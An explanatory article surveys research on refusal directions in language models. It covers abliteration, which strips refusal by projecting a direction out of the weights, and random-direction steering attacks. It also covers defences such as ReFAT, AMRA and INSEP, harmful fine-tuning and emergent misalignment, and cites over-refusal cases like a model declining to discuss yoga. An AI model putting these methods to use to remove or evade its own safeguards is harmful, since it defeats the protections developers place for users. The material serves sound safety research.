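Dang and Ngo's experiments also come close to a direct test of the symmetry hypothesis. Activations on harmless requests share a large common component, and in some models the refusal direction overlaps with it. Deleting the direction in those models also disturbs ordinary answers. It weakens refusal less, too, because part of the direction is common to harmful and harmless requests.

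The researchers removed this overlap and compared the resulting "centred" direction with the original. They used both directions to weaken refusal, as an attacker would, and to strengthen it against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal), as a defender would. The table shows attack success rates, which attackers want to raise by weakening refusal and defenders want to lower by strengthening it. The figures for strengthened refusal are the lowest reached while fewer than 10% of the outputs collapsed into repetition.

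| Model | Overlap | Refusal weakened: original | Refusal weakened: centred | Refusal strengthened: original | Refusal strengthened: centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 52.3% | 50.1% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 33.6% | 62.6% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 14.4% | 14.0% | 16.5% | 14.1% |

Centring made little difference to the attacker or the defender in Qwen, where there was almost no overlap to remove. In Llama it helped both. The attacker's success rate nearly doubled, and the edit substantially changed 33.5% of ordinary answers instead of 45.8%. The defender cut the jailbreak success rate from 3.3% to 0.5%, but the model also refused 16% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 6% with the original direction.

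In Gemma, centring the direction mainly reduced unwanted side effects. When the original direction was used to weaken refusal, half of the outputs became repetitive, compared with 1% for the centred direction. For defenders, centring reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 43.6% to 35.3%.

Removing overlap helped both attackers and defenders in the models that had overlap, as the hypothesis predicts. The sizes of the effects don't fit the hypothesis, because in Llama the attacker gained more and lost less than the defender. This evidence covers only three models and one direction, which Dang and Ngo improved after training. Nobody has run the same comparison on two models whose training left their concepts entangled to different degrees.

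### Some behaviours are easier to remove than others

The attacker in these experiments also has the easier target, because refusal often depends on the first few words of an answer. Emotional tone runs through a whole text, and toxic tone probably does too. Dang and Ngo repeated their tests on emotions in short stories. Deleting the centred direction for an emotion at three times the normal strength removed 60% of the words associated with it, but the share of stories that a judge model labelled with that emotion fell by only 19 percentage points. More than half of the answers to unrelated questions also changed substantially. However, Li and colleagues reduced toxicity a great deal by intervening throughout the network, so part of the difficulty may come from editing at such a late stage.

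Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *SteeringSafety*, using five steering methods on three models. Removing refusal worked better than reducing hallucination or bias. On two of the models, the two best methods closed more than half of the gap between the original compliance rate and full compliance. The researchers caution that the behaviours started from different levels, which makes direct comparison difficult. They also didn't test strengthening refusal, because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. Dang and Ngo's results suggest that strengthening refusal can do less damage than that, though the damage is still considerable.

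The side effects that Siu and colleagues measured don't matter equally to attackers and defenders. Removing refusal lowered accuracy on questions of everyday morality by as much as 26 points, but that need not bother an attacker who wants an answer to a harmful request. Steering against hallucination shifted models' political answers by up to 25 points to the right or 28 to the left, depending on the model, which a company with millions of users could hardly ignore. In practice, an attacker cares only about side effects that spoil the harmful output, whereas the worked example with toxicity and formality counted every side effect against both sides.

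### Attacks that don't need a clean direction

Attackers may also succeed without a direction for any harmful concept. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered safety-trained models in random directions. Without steering, the models complied with none of 100 harmful requests. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. For Llama 3.1 8B, compliance averaged 4.6% over 1,000 random directions, at a strength that lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by less than 1%. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so they don't account for the increase.

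A random direction is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so overlap between the two can't explain this result. Korznikov and colleagues also tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can interpret. These directions raised compliance about as much as random ones, and 817 of them got the model to answer at least one harmful request. The most effective ones represented innocuous ideas such as brand identity, and harmful features had cosines near zero with a known refusal direction. The researchers suggest that steering disrupts the processing that leads to a refusal.

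That would also explain why deleting a random direction did almost nothing in Dang and Ngo's experiments. An activation has only a small component along a random direction, so deleting that component changes the activation by only a percent or two. By contrast, Korznikov and colleagues added vectors that were large compared with the activation.

This kind of attack is unreliable. No single feature worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests, and success with one category of request didn't reliably predict success with another. Vectors that combined several successful random directions did about four times as well on average, although the gain varied a lot between models. A direction for refusal seems far more effective on Llama 3.1 8B, judging by Dang and Ngo's 62.6%, though the two studies used different requests. A clean direction therefore helps an attacker, but keeping the concept entangled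 wouldn't prevent attacks.

Crude disruption helps defenders in some cases and attackers in others. A protein model has to get a long sequence right to produce a working toxin, so damaging the model made its output less dangerous as well as less useful. But disruption can also damage a safeguard such as refusal. The models in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments were already refusing every request, so disturbing them could only increase compliance.

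Developers can cause the same disturbance by accident. In *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), the researchers steered models in ways a developer might for ordinary commercial reasons, then sent them 400 harmful requests. Steering Llama-3-8B to be more compliant reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers did it by reversing a refusal direction. The more telling evidence is that steering Llama-2-7B to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, raised the attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%, while the share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%.

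Jailbreaks also became more effective. One automated method succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 89% against the JSON-steered version and 95% against the compliance-steered version. The attacker in these tests could only send text, not control the steering. Steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin.

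A provider that steers against toxicity therefore needs to check that it hasn't weakened refusal. Steering doesn't always have this effect, since strong steering made Li and colleagues' models harder to attack. Xiong and colleagues also reduced the problem in a preliminary test by including harmful requests among the examples they used to compute the direction.

### A defence has to work every time

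A provider steers in order to keep harmful output from every user, but an attacker may need only one good answer. This difference matters because steering is inconsistent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes how a direction that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Suppose that steering fails on 1% of inputs and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is then

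$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

In practice, steering failures probably cluster around certain kinds of input. Most users would then encounter fewer of them, but someone who found one could repeat it. Li and colleagues report average toxicity over thousands of prompts, and that average could be low even if steering did nothing on a few of them. Steering is also inconsistent for attackers, but they can discard the outputs where it fails.

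Removing one particular direction wouldn't necessarily stop them either. The same thesis compared seven ways of writing the examples used to compute a direction. The resulting directions for the same behaviour differed noticeably but worked about equally well.

A provider that steers all the time also causes side effects in every conversation, whereas an attacker can switch steering on for a single request. The provider can reduce these side effects by steering only when a detector flags the input. Dang and Ngo tried this on Gemma-2-9B with the original refusal direction. Strengthening refusal on every input stopped all the jailbreaks that produced fluent text, but the model then refused 91% of the harmless prompts and nearly a third of its outputs collapsed. When they applied the same edit only to flagged inputs, the model refused 22% of the harmless prompts and none of its outputs collapsed,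 but jailbreaks succeeded 19.5% of the time, compared with 34.8% without any steering.

Better detection is the one benefit of a clearer representation that goes mostly to the defender, because an attacker already knows which requests are harmful. Training that makes a harmful concept clearer should therefore help the defender more on a hosted model, where users normally can't steer. Once the weights are public, an attacker can steer with the same direction or run the model without the defender's steering and detector.

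## Why does removing one direction stop refusals, and can training prevent it?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so unlike steering or a detector, this safeguard stays with the model when someone copies the weights. But models tend to represent refusal cleanly too, which lets an attacker remove it without damaging much else.

### How one direction controls refusal

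Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made it refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed the direction, the models answered harmful instructions they had previously refused.

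Removing a direction means projecting it out of each activation:

$$h' = h - r\,(r^\top h) = (I - r r^\top)\,h,$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The product $r^\top h$ is a single number, the amount of the activation that lies along $r$. An activation with 5 units along the refusal direction loses those 5 units, and one with 0.2 units loses 0.2. Everything at right angles to $r$ stays the same. Arditi and colleagues applied the projection throughout the network, so no layer could pass on a signal along that line.

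The same projection works on the weights. Multiplying a matrix by $(I - r r^\top)$ stops it from writing anything along $r$, and doing this to every matrix that writes into the activations has exactly the same effect as editing the activations. The edited model needs no special software to run. Practitioners call this weight edit *abliteration*, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. They ran each model with and without its default system prompt, a text that the developer places before the conversation. These are the attack success rates for four of the models:

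| Model | No attack | Ablation, default system prompt | Ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, blocked much of the attack, but someone who has the weights can leave the prompt out.

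Removing the direction had small side effects. In the largest model of each family, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on MMLU and 1.5 on grade-school maths. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Editing a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful answers. But attackers could already fine-tune refusals away, so the researchers didn't think their method substantially changed the risks of releasing weights.

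### Why removing refusal does less damage than adding it

The arithmetic of projection helps explain why removing $r$ has small side effects. If the activations for harmless requests have almost no component along $r$, removing that component hardly changes them. Adding a fixed amount of $r$ shifts every activation equally, whether the request is harmful or not. An attacker who removes refusal can therefore leave ordinary answers nearly intact, while a defender who adds it makes the model refuse harmless requests too, such as questions about yoga.

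Harmless requests don't always meet that condition, and Dang and Ngo's centring addresses this problem. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that setting the component to zero could make a model noticeably worse, so they set it to its average value for harmless requests instead.

Defenders do worse even when they steer along a direction for harm instead of one for refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines the prefill jailbreak, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer so that the model seems to have already agreed. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, a detector based on the harm direction caught every harmful prompt under attack with no false alarms. Adding the same direction restored refusals of harmful requests to 71–83% at best, but the model then refused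 40–50% of harmless ones.

Attackers who can only send text can also exploit the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues measured how successful jailbreaks from four methods shifted the activations of harmful requests, and found that all four moved them roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for plainly worded harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. A defence that protects refusal from ablation might therefore also help a hosted model, even though its users can't edit the model.

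### One direction or many?

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof. They hadn't shown that the direction was the only one that controlled refusal, and they acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as danger.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others. They used gradient descent to search for directions that made refusal steadily more likely when added and that, when deleted, made a model answer harmful requests without changing its harmless answers. This turned up whole regions of suitable directions, which they call concept cones:

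$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\},$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular directions and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. Any mixture of the $b_i$ with no negative amounts controls refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions in a cone worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

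Deleting one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. When the researchers deleted a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference, the mean difference also became weaker in later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if deleting either one left the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed. In Gemma-2-2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional one of these deleted, and once four were deleted it exceeded the rate from deleting the mean difference. The search used the same target answers throughout, so it may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

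The refusal direction also varies with the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, questions too vague to answer and requests for things a model can't do. The cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4–0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model declined, for instance by citing a policy or asking for more information.

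Deleting directions showed the difference between the categories more clearly. After the researchers removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still declined about 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. This is close to ideal for an attacker, because the edited model helps with harmful requests and can still point out when a question makes no sense.

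*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many directions are needed to control refusal. It defines a behaviour as having $t$ steering dimensions if using more directions improves control up to $t$ and barely improves it after that. Control means that adding the directions brings out the behaviour and deleting them suppresses it. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but even five were not enough when a system prompt instructed the model to refuse everything. Deleting those five had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B and made Qwen2.5-3B incoherent. The study covered only those two models.

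These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An attacker needs only one direction whose removal stops refusals, and for safety refusals there seems to be at least one. A developer who wants to prevent this attack has to protect against the removal of every such direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues found many.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

Models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so an attacker who removes refusal doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to recognize harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this barely affected the internal representation of harmfulness. A detector based on that representation matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta built to screen for unsafe content. A company that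 lets customers fine-tune its models could therefore still detect harmful requests after a customer has trained the refusals away.

Harmfulness also seems to be readable from more than one direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from weapons to employment scams, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In all but one layer, a single shared direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes' directions. But when the researchers deleted each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probes were accurate too. The original probes' average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on other datasets, so some of the new probes' accuracy probably came from quirks of the training sets, which had only ten prompts per category.

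*HARC* fine-tunes a model to couple its separate harmfulness and refusal directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to a refusal. This should help against jailbreaks that suppress one of the two. It is less clear whether it would help against ablation, because tightly coupled directions might be easier to remove with a single edit.

### Training refusal to survive the edit

Recent models don't consistently resist ablation better than older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models after attacks on their refusal directions. The newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it, depending on the pair and the method. Developers who want resistance therefore have to train for it specifically.

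One approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu and colleagues call their version ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training. Adversarial training in general looks for weights $\theta$ that hold up under the worst disturbance an attacker could cause:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; z_\theta(H_x + \delta)\right],$$

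where $H_x$ stands for the activations on a harmful request, $\delta$ is a disturbance of limited size and $z_\theta$ measures how strongly the model prefers refusing to complying. Finding the worst $\delta$ for every request usually takes a long search. Yu and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction comes close to the worst case and costs almost nothing to compute. ReFAT therefore recalculates the direction from random instructions as training proceeds, removes it from the activations of harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse them. The model has to learn to rely on other signs that a request is harmful.

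According to Young, ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation, which removes the refusal direction, from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B. DeepRefusal removes the direction at random during fine-tuning so that the model learns to rebuild its refusals, and it cut attack success by about 95%. Training on extended refusals spreads the refusal signal over many tokens of the answer. Ablation lowered refusal by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models.

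These defences leave the activations for harmful and harmless requests far apart, so an attacker can compute a new mean difference from the defended model. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences this way on Qwen2.5-7B, using a classifier that scored answers from 0 to 1 for harmful compliance. After ablation, the undefended model scored 0.801 and the ReFAT model 0.734. The best of 100 ReFAT configurations still scored about 0.6. ART, which its developers proposed as an addition to defences against harmful fine-tuning, scored 0.160.

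The two results for ReFAT are hard to reconcile. The studies used different models and scoring methods, and Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose where in the network to edit. ReFAT may also work better on some models than others, but developers can't count on a defence that depends so much on the setup.

### Hiding the signal

Developers can also try to keep attackers from finding the direction in the first place. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, does this by replacing the refusal signal with a random substitute. The method, AMRA, edits the matrices that write into the activations. In the simplest case, with one refusal direction $r$ and one random vector $a$, a matrix that used to write $y$ now writes

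$$y' = y + (a - r)(r^\top y) = (I - r r^\top)\,y + a\,(r^\top y).$$

The first term is the attacker's projection, which removes everything along $r$. The second writes the same amount of signal along $a$, a direction Truong calls an alias. AMRA then adjusts the matrices that read the activations to give the same output for the altered signal as they did for the original.

Truong's refusal score is higher when a model leans more towards refusing. Ablation lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 in an ordinary Llama-3-8B, but only to 7.8 in one with AMRA. In Gemma-2-9B, the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without AMRA and to −1.3 with it, so the attack still partly worked. Gemma's accuracy on grade-school maths also dropped from 56% to 34%, although Llama lost little ability. Truong adds that the defence is useless if the unprotected weights are already public, because an attacker can edit those instead.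 The same is true of any defence that a developer adds after releasing a model's weights.

Decoys give the attacker something else to find. In one version, the developer plants a strong artificial signal that dominates the mean difference, so the attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place. Young reports that this cut the success rate of an automated ablation tool on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. Another version protects harmful knowledge instead of refusal. The attacker can remove refusal, but the model then gives false answers to most hazardous requests.

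### How INSEP blurs the direction

INSEP, published in November 2026 by Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, brings the activations for harmful and harmless requests together along the line that an attacker would measure. For each layer $\ell$, it computes a separability ratio:

$$d_\ell = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]},$$

where $U$ is a set of harmful requests, $S$ is a set of harmless ones, and $p$ is the position of an activation along their mean difference. The ratio is large when the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each. It closely resembles the measure that Bhattarai and Alhanai found to predict how well steering works, but INSEP tries to make it as small as possible. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't help, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor.

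Training repeats four steps:

1. It draws a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones.
2. A selection procedure, playing the part of the attacker, picks the half of each batch that makes the two groups easiest to tell apart along a chosen axis.
3. It recomputes the mean difference from the selected requests, as an attacker would after any change to the model, and calculates the separability ratios.
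4. It adjusts a low-rank adapter to reduce those ratios while keeping the model's behaviour the same.

The last condition is essential, because a model could easily make the two groups inseparable by losing the concept of a harmful request altogether, and its refusals with it. INSEP therefore minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d \frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R} + \lambda_c \mathcal{C} + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}.$$

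Here, $d(\theta)/d(\theta_0)$ is the separability divided by its value at the start of training, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term. $\mathcal{R}$ grows if the model becomes less likely to repeat its original refusals of harmful requests, and $\mathcal{C}$ grows if it becomes less likely to give its original answers to harmless ones. $\mathcal{P}$ grows if the model stops refusing when an attacker has written an agreeable opening to its reply.

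In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were 2.13 units apart along the measured line before training, with a spread of 0.39 within each group and a ratio of about 15. After training, the averages were 0.09 apart, the spread was 1.33, and the ratio was about 0.002.

Blurring accounts for only part of the protection. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score after ablation was 0.052 with the full method, 0.381 without the separability term, and 0.430 when random choice also replaced the adversarial selection. The undefended model scored 0.801, so roughly half of the improvement came from training the model to preserve its behaviour, including its refusals after agreeable openings.

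### Why the lowest harm score is misleading

AMRA scored even lower than INSEP after ablation, at 0.041. Brugere and colleagues also checked whether the defended models still gave coherent answers that addressed the question:

| Defence | Harm after ablation | Harm after automated search for the best edit | Coherent answers | Direct answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 78.2% |
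| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.847 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 78.2% |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.598 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 77.7% |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.048 | 53.8% | 52.7% | 66.3% |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 78.3% |

Almost half of the AMRA model's answers were incoherent, and it refused a third of harmless requests. A classifier that only detects harmful content scores gibberish as perfectly safe. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied safety by the worst of three quality measures and by the share of MMLU accuracy that the model retained. On this combined score, AMRA got 0.416, below the undefended model's 0.471, while INSEP got 0.864.

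This comparison is a little unfair to AMRA because the table uses default settings, whereas Truong had tuned them separately for each model. After a search for better settings, AMRA gave coherent answers 88% of the time and its combined score rose to 0.743. The result also varied widely between training runs.

Across the benchmark's eight models, which have 1 to 14 billion weights, INSEP lowered the average harm score after ablation from 0.455 to 0.080. It worked least well on Mistral-7B, where the score was still 0.318, and it made Phi-4 refuse 22% of harmless requests. The most effective attack on four of the INSEP models removed several local directions, which the method isn't designed to blur.

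### Attacks that INSEP may not stop

Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark, but they ran a short test on Llama 3.2 1B. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the INSEP model scored 0.717 for harm and the undefended model scored 0.727. None of the other defences helped much either. INSEP blocks the removal of a single direction, which is a particularly easy attack, but an attacker with some harmful examples can fine-tune the model instead.

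The researchers also didn't test an attacker who searches for new directions on the defended model itself. Wollschläger and colleagues' method searches for any direction that changes the model's behaviour, whether or not harmful and harmless requests differ along it, so blurring the mean difference might not hinder it at all.

In tests of simpler adaptive attacks on Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who estimated the direction from prompts unrelated to INSEP's training data reached a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model. Attackers who could also measure the direction at other tokens raised the highest score to 0.328. Extending the training to those tokens lowered it to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps.

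### Do defenders lose their probes?

Providers may still be able to detect harmful requests after INSEP, even if it makes them look like harmless ones inside the model, but this depends on the detector. When Brugere and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, a detector based on the mean difference stopped working, with its AUROC falling from 0.997 to 0.488. A probe that accounts for how much activations vary in each direction still scored 0.999, because it can pick up a small but consistent difference in a direction where activations otherwise vary little.

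An attacker can train the same probe, so the researchers checked whether removing its direction would stop refusals. On the undefended model, this raised harm to 0.395, less than the 0.540 from removing the mean-difference direction. On the INSEP model, harm reached only 0.036. This agrees with Dang and Ngo's finding that a direction can be good for detection but poor for controlling the model.

But the probe's near-perfect score probably overstates its value. Even in the model without defence training, the probe's direction separated harmful from harmless prompts at the first layer, before any processing related to refusal. The researchers therefore conclude that it tracks the content of the prompt. It might simply respond to words typical of harmful prompts, as Maruyama and Pace's probes apparently did on a nearly untrained model. The test used ordinary prompts, and a jailbreak that disguises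 a request could avoid those words. Nobody has reported how well probes detect jailbreaks in a model trained with INSEP.

### Can a developer blur refusal and sharpen toxicity?

Developers could give models clearer representations of behaviours they want to remove, as Li and colleagues suggest for toxicity, and blur the representations of behaviours they want to keep, as INSEP does for refusal. The two approaches seem contradictory, but they differ in who needs to edit the model. A developer who steers a model away from toxicity has to find the toxicity direction, so blurring it would get in the developer's way. A model that has learned to refuse does so without any editing, so only an attacker needs the refusal direction.

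The two might interfere. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may mix refusal with recognition of harm. Toxic training data that helps a model recognise toxicity could also push harmful and harmless requests further apart, making the difference easier for an attacker to measure. INSEP could cause the opposite problem by pulling toxic and inoffensive text together along the direction a developer uses for steering. Its behavioural terms preserve refusals and ordinary answers but don't protect a toxicity direction.

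Nobody seems to have combined INSEP with pretraining on toxic text. A first experiment could apply INSEP to models pretrained with and without such text, then measure how well steering still reduces toxicity and how much harm ablation still causes. Li and colleagues' models would need safety training first, because ablation can only remove refusals that a model has learned.

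## Does a clean representation make harmful fine-tuning cheaper?

Attackers who fine-tune a model don't need to find a direction, because the training algorithm searches for weight changes that make the harmful examples more likely. A direction that already exists could still shorten that search. If a model can write toxic text but has been trained not to, a few examples might bring the behaviour back, whereas teaching a model to write toxic text from scratch should take many more.

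### The argument from small changes

Consider one weight matrix that reads an input $x$ and writes its output into the activation. An attacker wants it to write an extra $c$ units along a harmful direction $v$, which has length one. The smallest change to the matrix that does this, and the size of that change, are

$$\Delta W = \frac{c}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\, v\,x^\top, \qquad \lVert \Delta W\rVert = \frac{c}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

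This is a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of low-rank adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training has to find only 8,192 numbers, which is one reason to expect a few examples to be enough. Given a different input $x'$, the changed matrix adds $c\,(x \cdot x')/\lVert x\rVert^2$ units along $v$, so the behaviour spreads to inputs that resemble $x$. The adapter works much like steering, except that its strength depends on the input and the attacker can save it in the weights.

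However, the formula doesn't depend on how clean $v$ is, so writing $c$ units along an entangled direction takes a change of the same size. Cleanliness could matter indirectly, because a push along an entangled direction disturbs other concepts, and an attacker who wants a capable model might have to train for longer to repair the damage. The attacker would also need a smaller $c$ in a model where each unit along $v$ has more effect on the output. So the argument gives a good reason to think that fine-tuning is easy when a model already represents the behaviour, but a much weaker reason to think that a cleaner representation makes it easier still.

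### Safety training leaves the behaviour in place

Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, in a passage that *Deep Ignorance* uses as an epigraph. Further fine-tuning can then revive a hidden capability with few examples. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO bypassed a model's toxicity without erasing it, and that steering could bring it back.

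That summary of Lee and colleagues' work comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers estimated how much each weight helped a model produce harmful answers, excluded the weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the most important of the rest to zero. Removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, about 40,000–80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks while largely preserving other abilities. Harmful answers fell sharply even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. However, the edited models became more cautious and refused some harmless requests.

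Safety training seems to create this separation. Removing harmful behaviour from Llama and Qwen models damaged other abilities less in the safety-trained versions than in the pretrained ones. In OLMo-3-7B, the separation first extended beyond refusal at the DPO stage of training. Factual knowledge was not separable in the same way.

When the researchers fine-tuned edited models on harmful examples, much of the harmful behaviour returned, although some answers looked harmful but contained nothing usable. This fits the argument from small changes, since the model still had most of what it needed. It doesn't show that the separation made recovery easier, because that would require comparing these models with ones in which harmful generation is less separate.

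### Narrow training, broad misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is better evidence that fine-tuning can exploit an existing direction. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

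Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasts two explanations of emergent misalignment. The first is that the model already represents different kinds of author before fine-tuning, and bad examples shift it towards a reckless or malicious one. The second, which doesn't require an existing representation, is that training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect everything else.

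Several results suggest that models already have a shared direction for misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in 2025 in models with fewer than a billion weights, and with rank-1 adapters. Soligo and colleagues found in the same year that models fine-tuned on different topics developed similar directions for misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes later work in which Soligo and colleagues found that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment on only one topic. An attacker who wants broad misalignment may therefore get it with little extra effort.

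Vetter and colleagues tested individual directions in four open models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17–35% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that had become more active, including those for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak attempts. Finally, they took versions of the models trained on good advice and steered each along about 30 of these features.

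Steering along about a fifth of the features caused misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, normally activates on attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" version of itself. Steering along it made 62% of answers misaligned while no more than 10% became incoherent. Fine-tuning made at most 35% of answers misaligned. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most almost never caused misalignment, so the effect depends on the direction of steering.

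Vetter and colleagues also tried to undo the misalignment by subtracting the same features from the fine-tuned models. Subtracting one feature from Gemma 2 9B reduced misalignment to about 1% for all three kinds of advice. But subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently reverse it. This is further evidence that clean representations don't help attackers and defenders equally, even when both use the same direction in the same kind of model.

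Nadaf extracted a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical answers twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Directions computed separately for four topics overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. They overlapped little with the directions for writing style (0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1), so by one standard this persona was fairly cleanly represented. Adding the persona to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

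### How strong is the case for a shared direction?

The steering experiments show that directions like these can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning works by strengthening them. Nadaf looked for that more directly by measuring how far the first training step moved the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code moved it further than the same code framed as educational, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. When Nadaf compared the directions of the steps, one computed from ordinary, harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the insecure-code step did. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the educational version.

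The internal signs of misalignment may also be less stable than the steering results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for them, and found that misalignment was sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. A difference in answer length accounted for most of the apparent, almost immediate recovery after a few good examples. When the researchers matched the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reversed misalignment with small amounts of harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment. Counts of the examples needed to change a behaviour in either direction therefore need careful controls.

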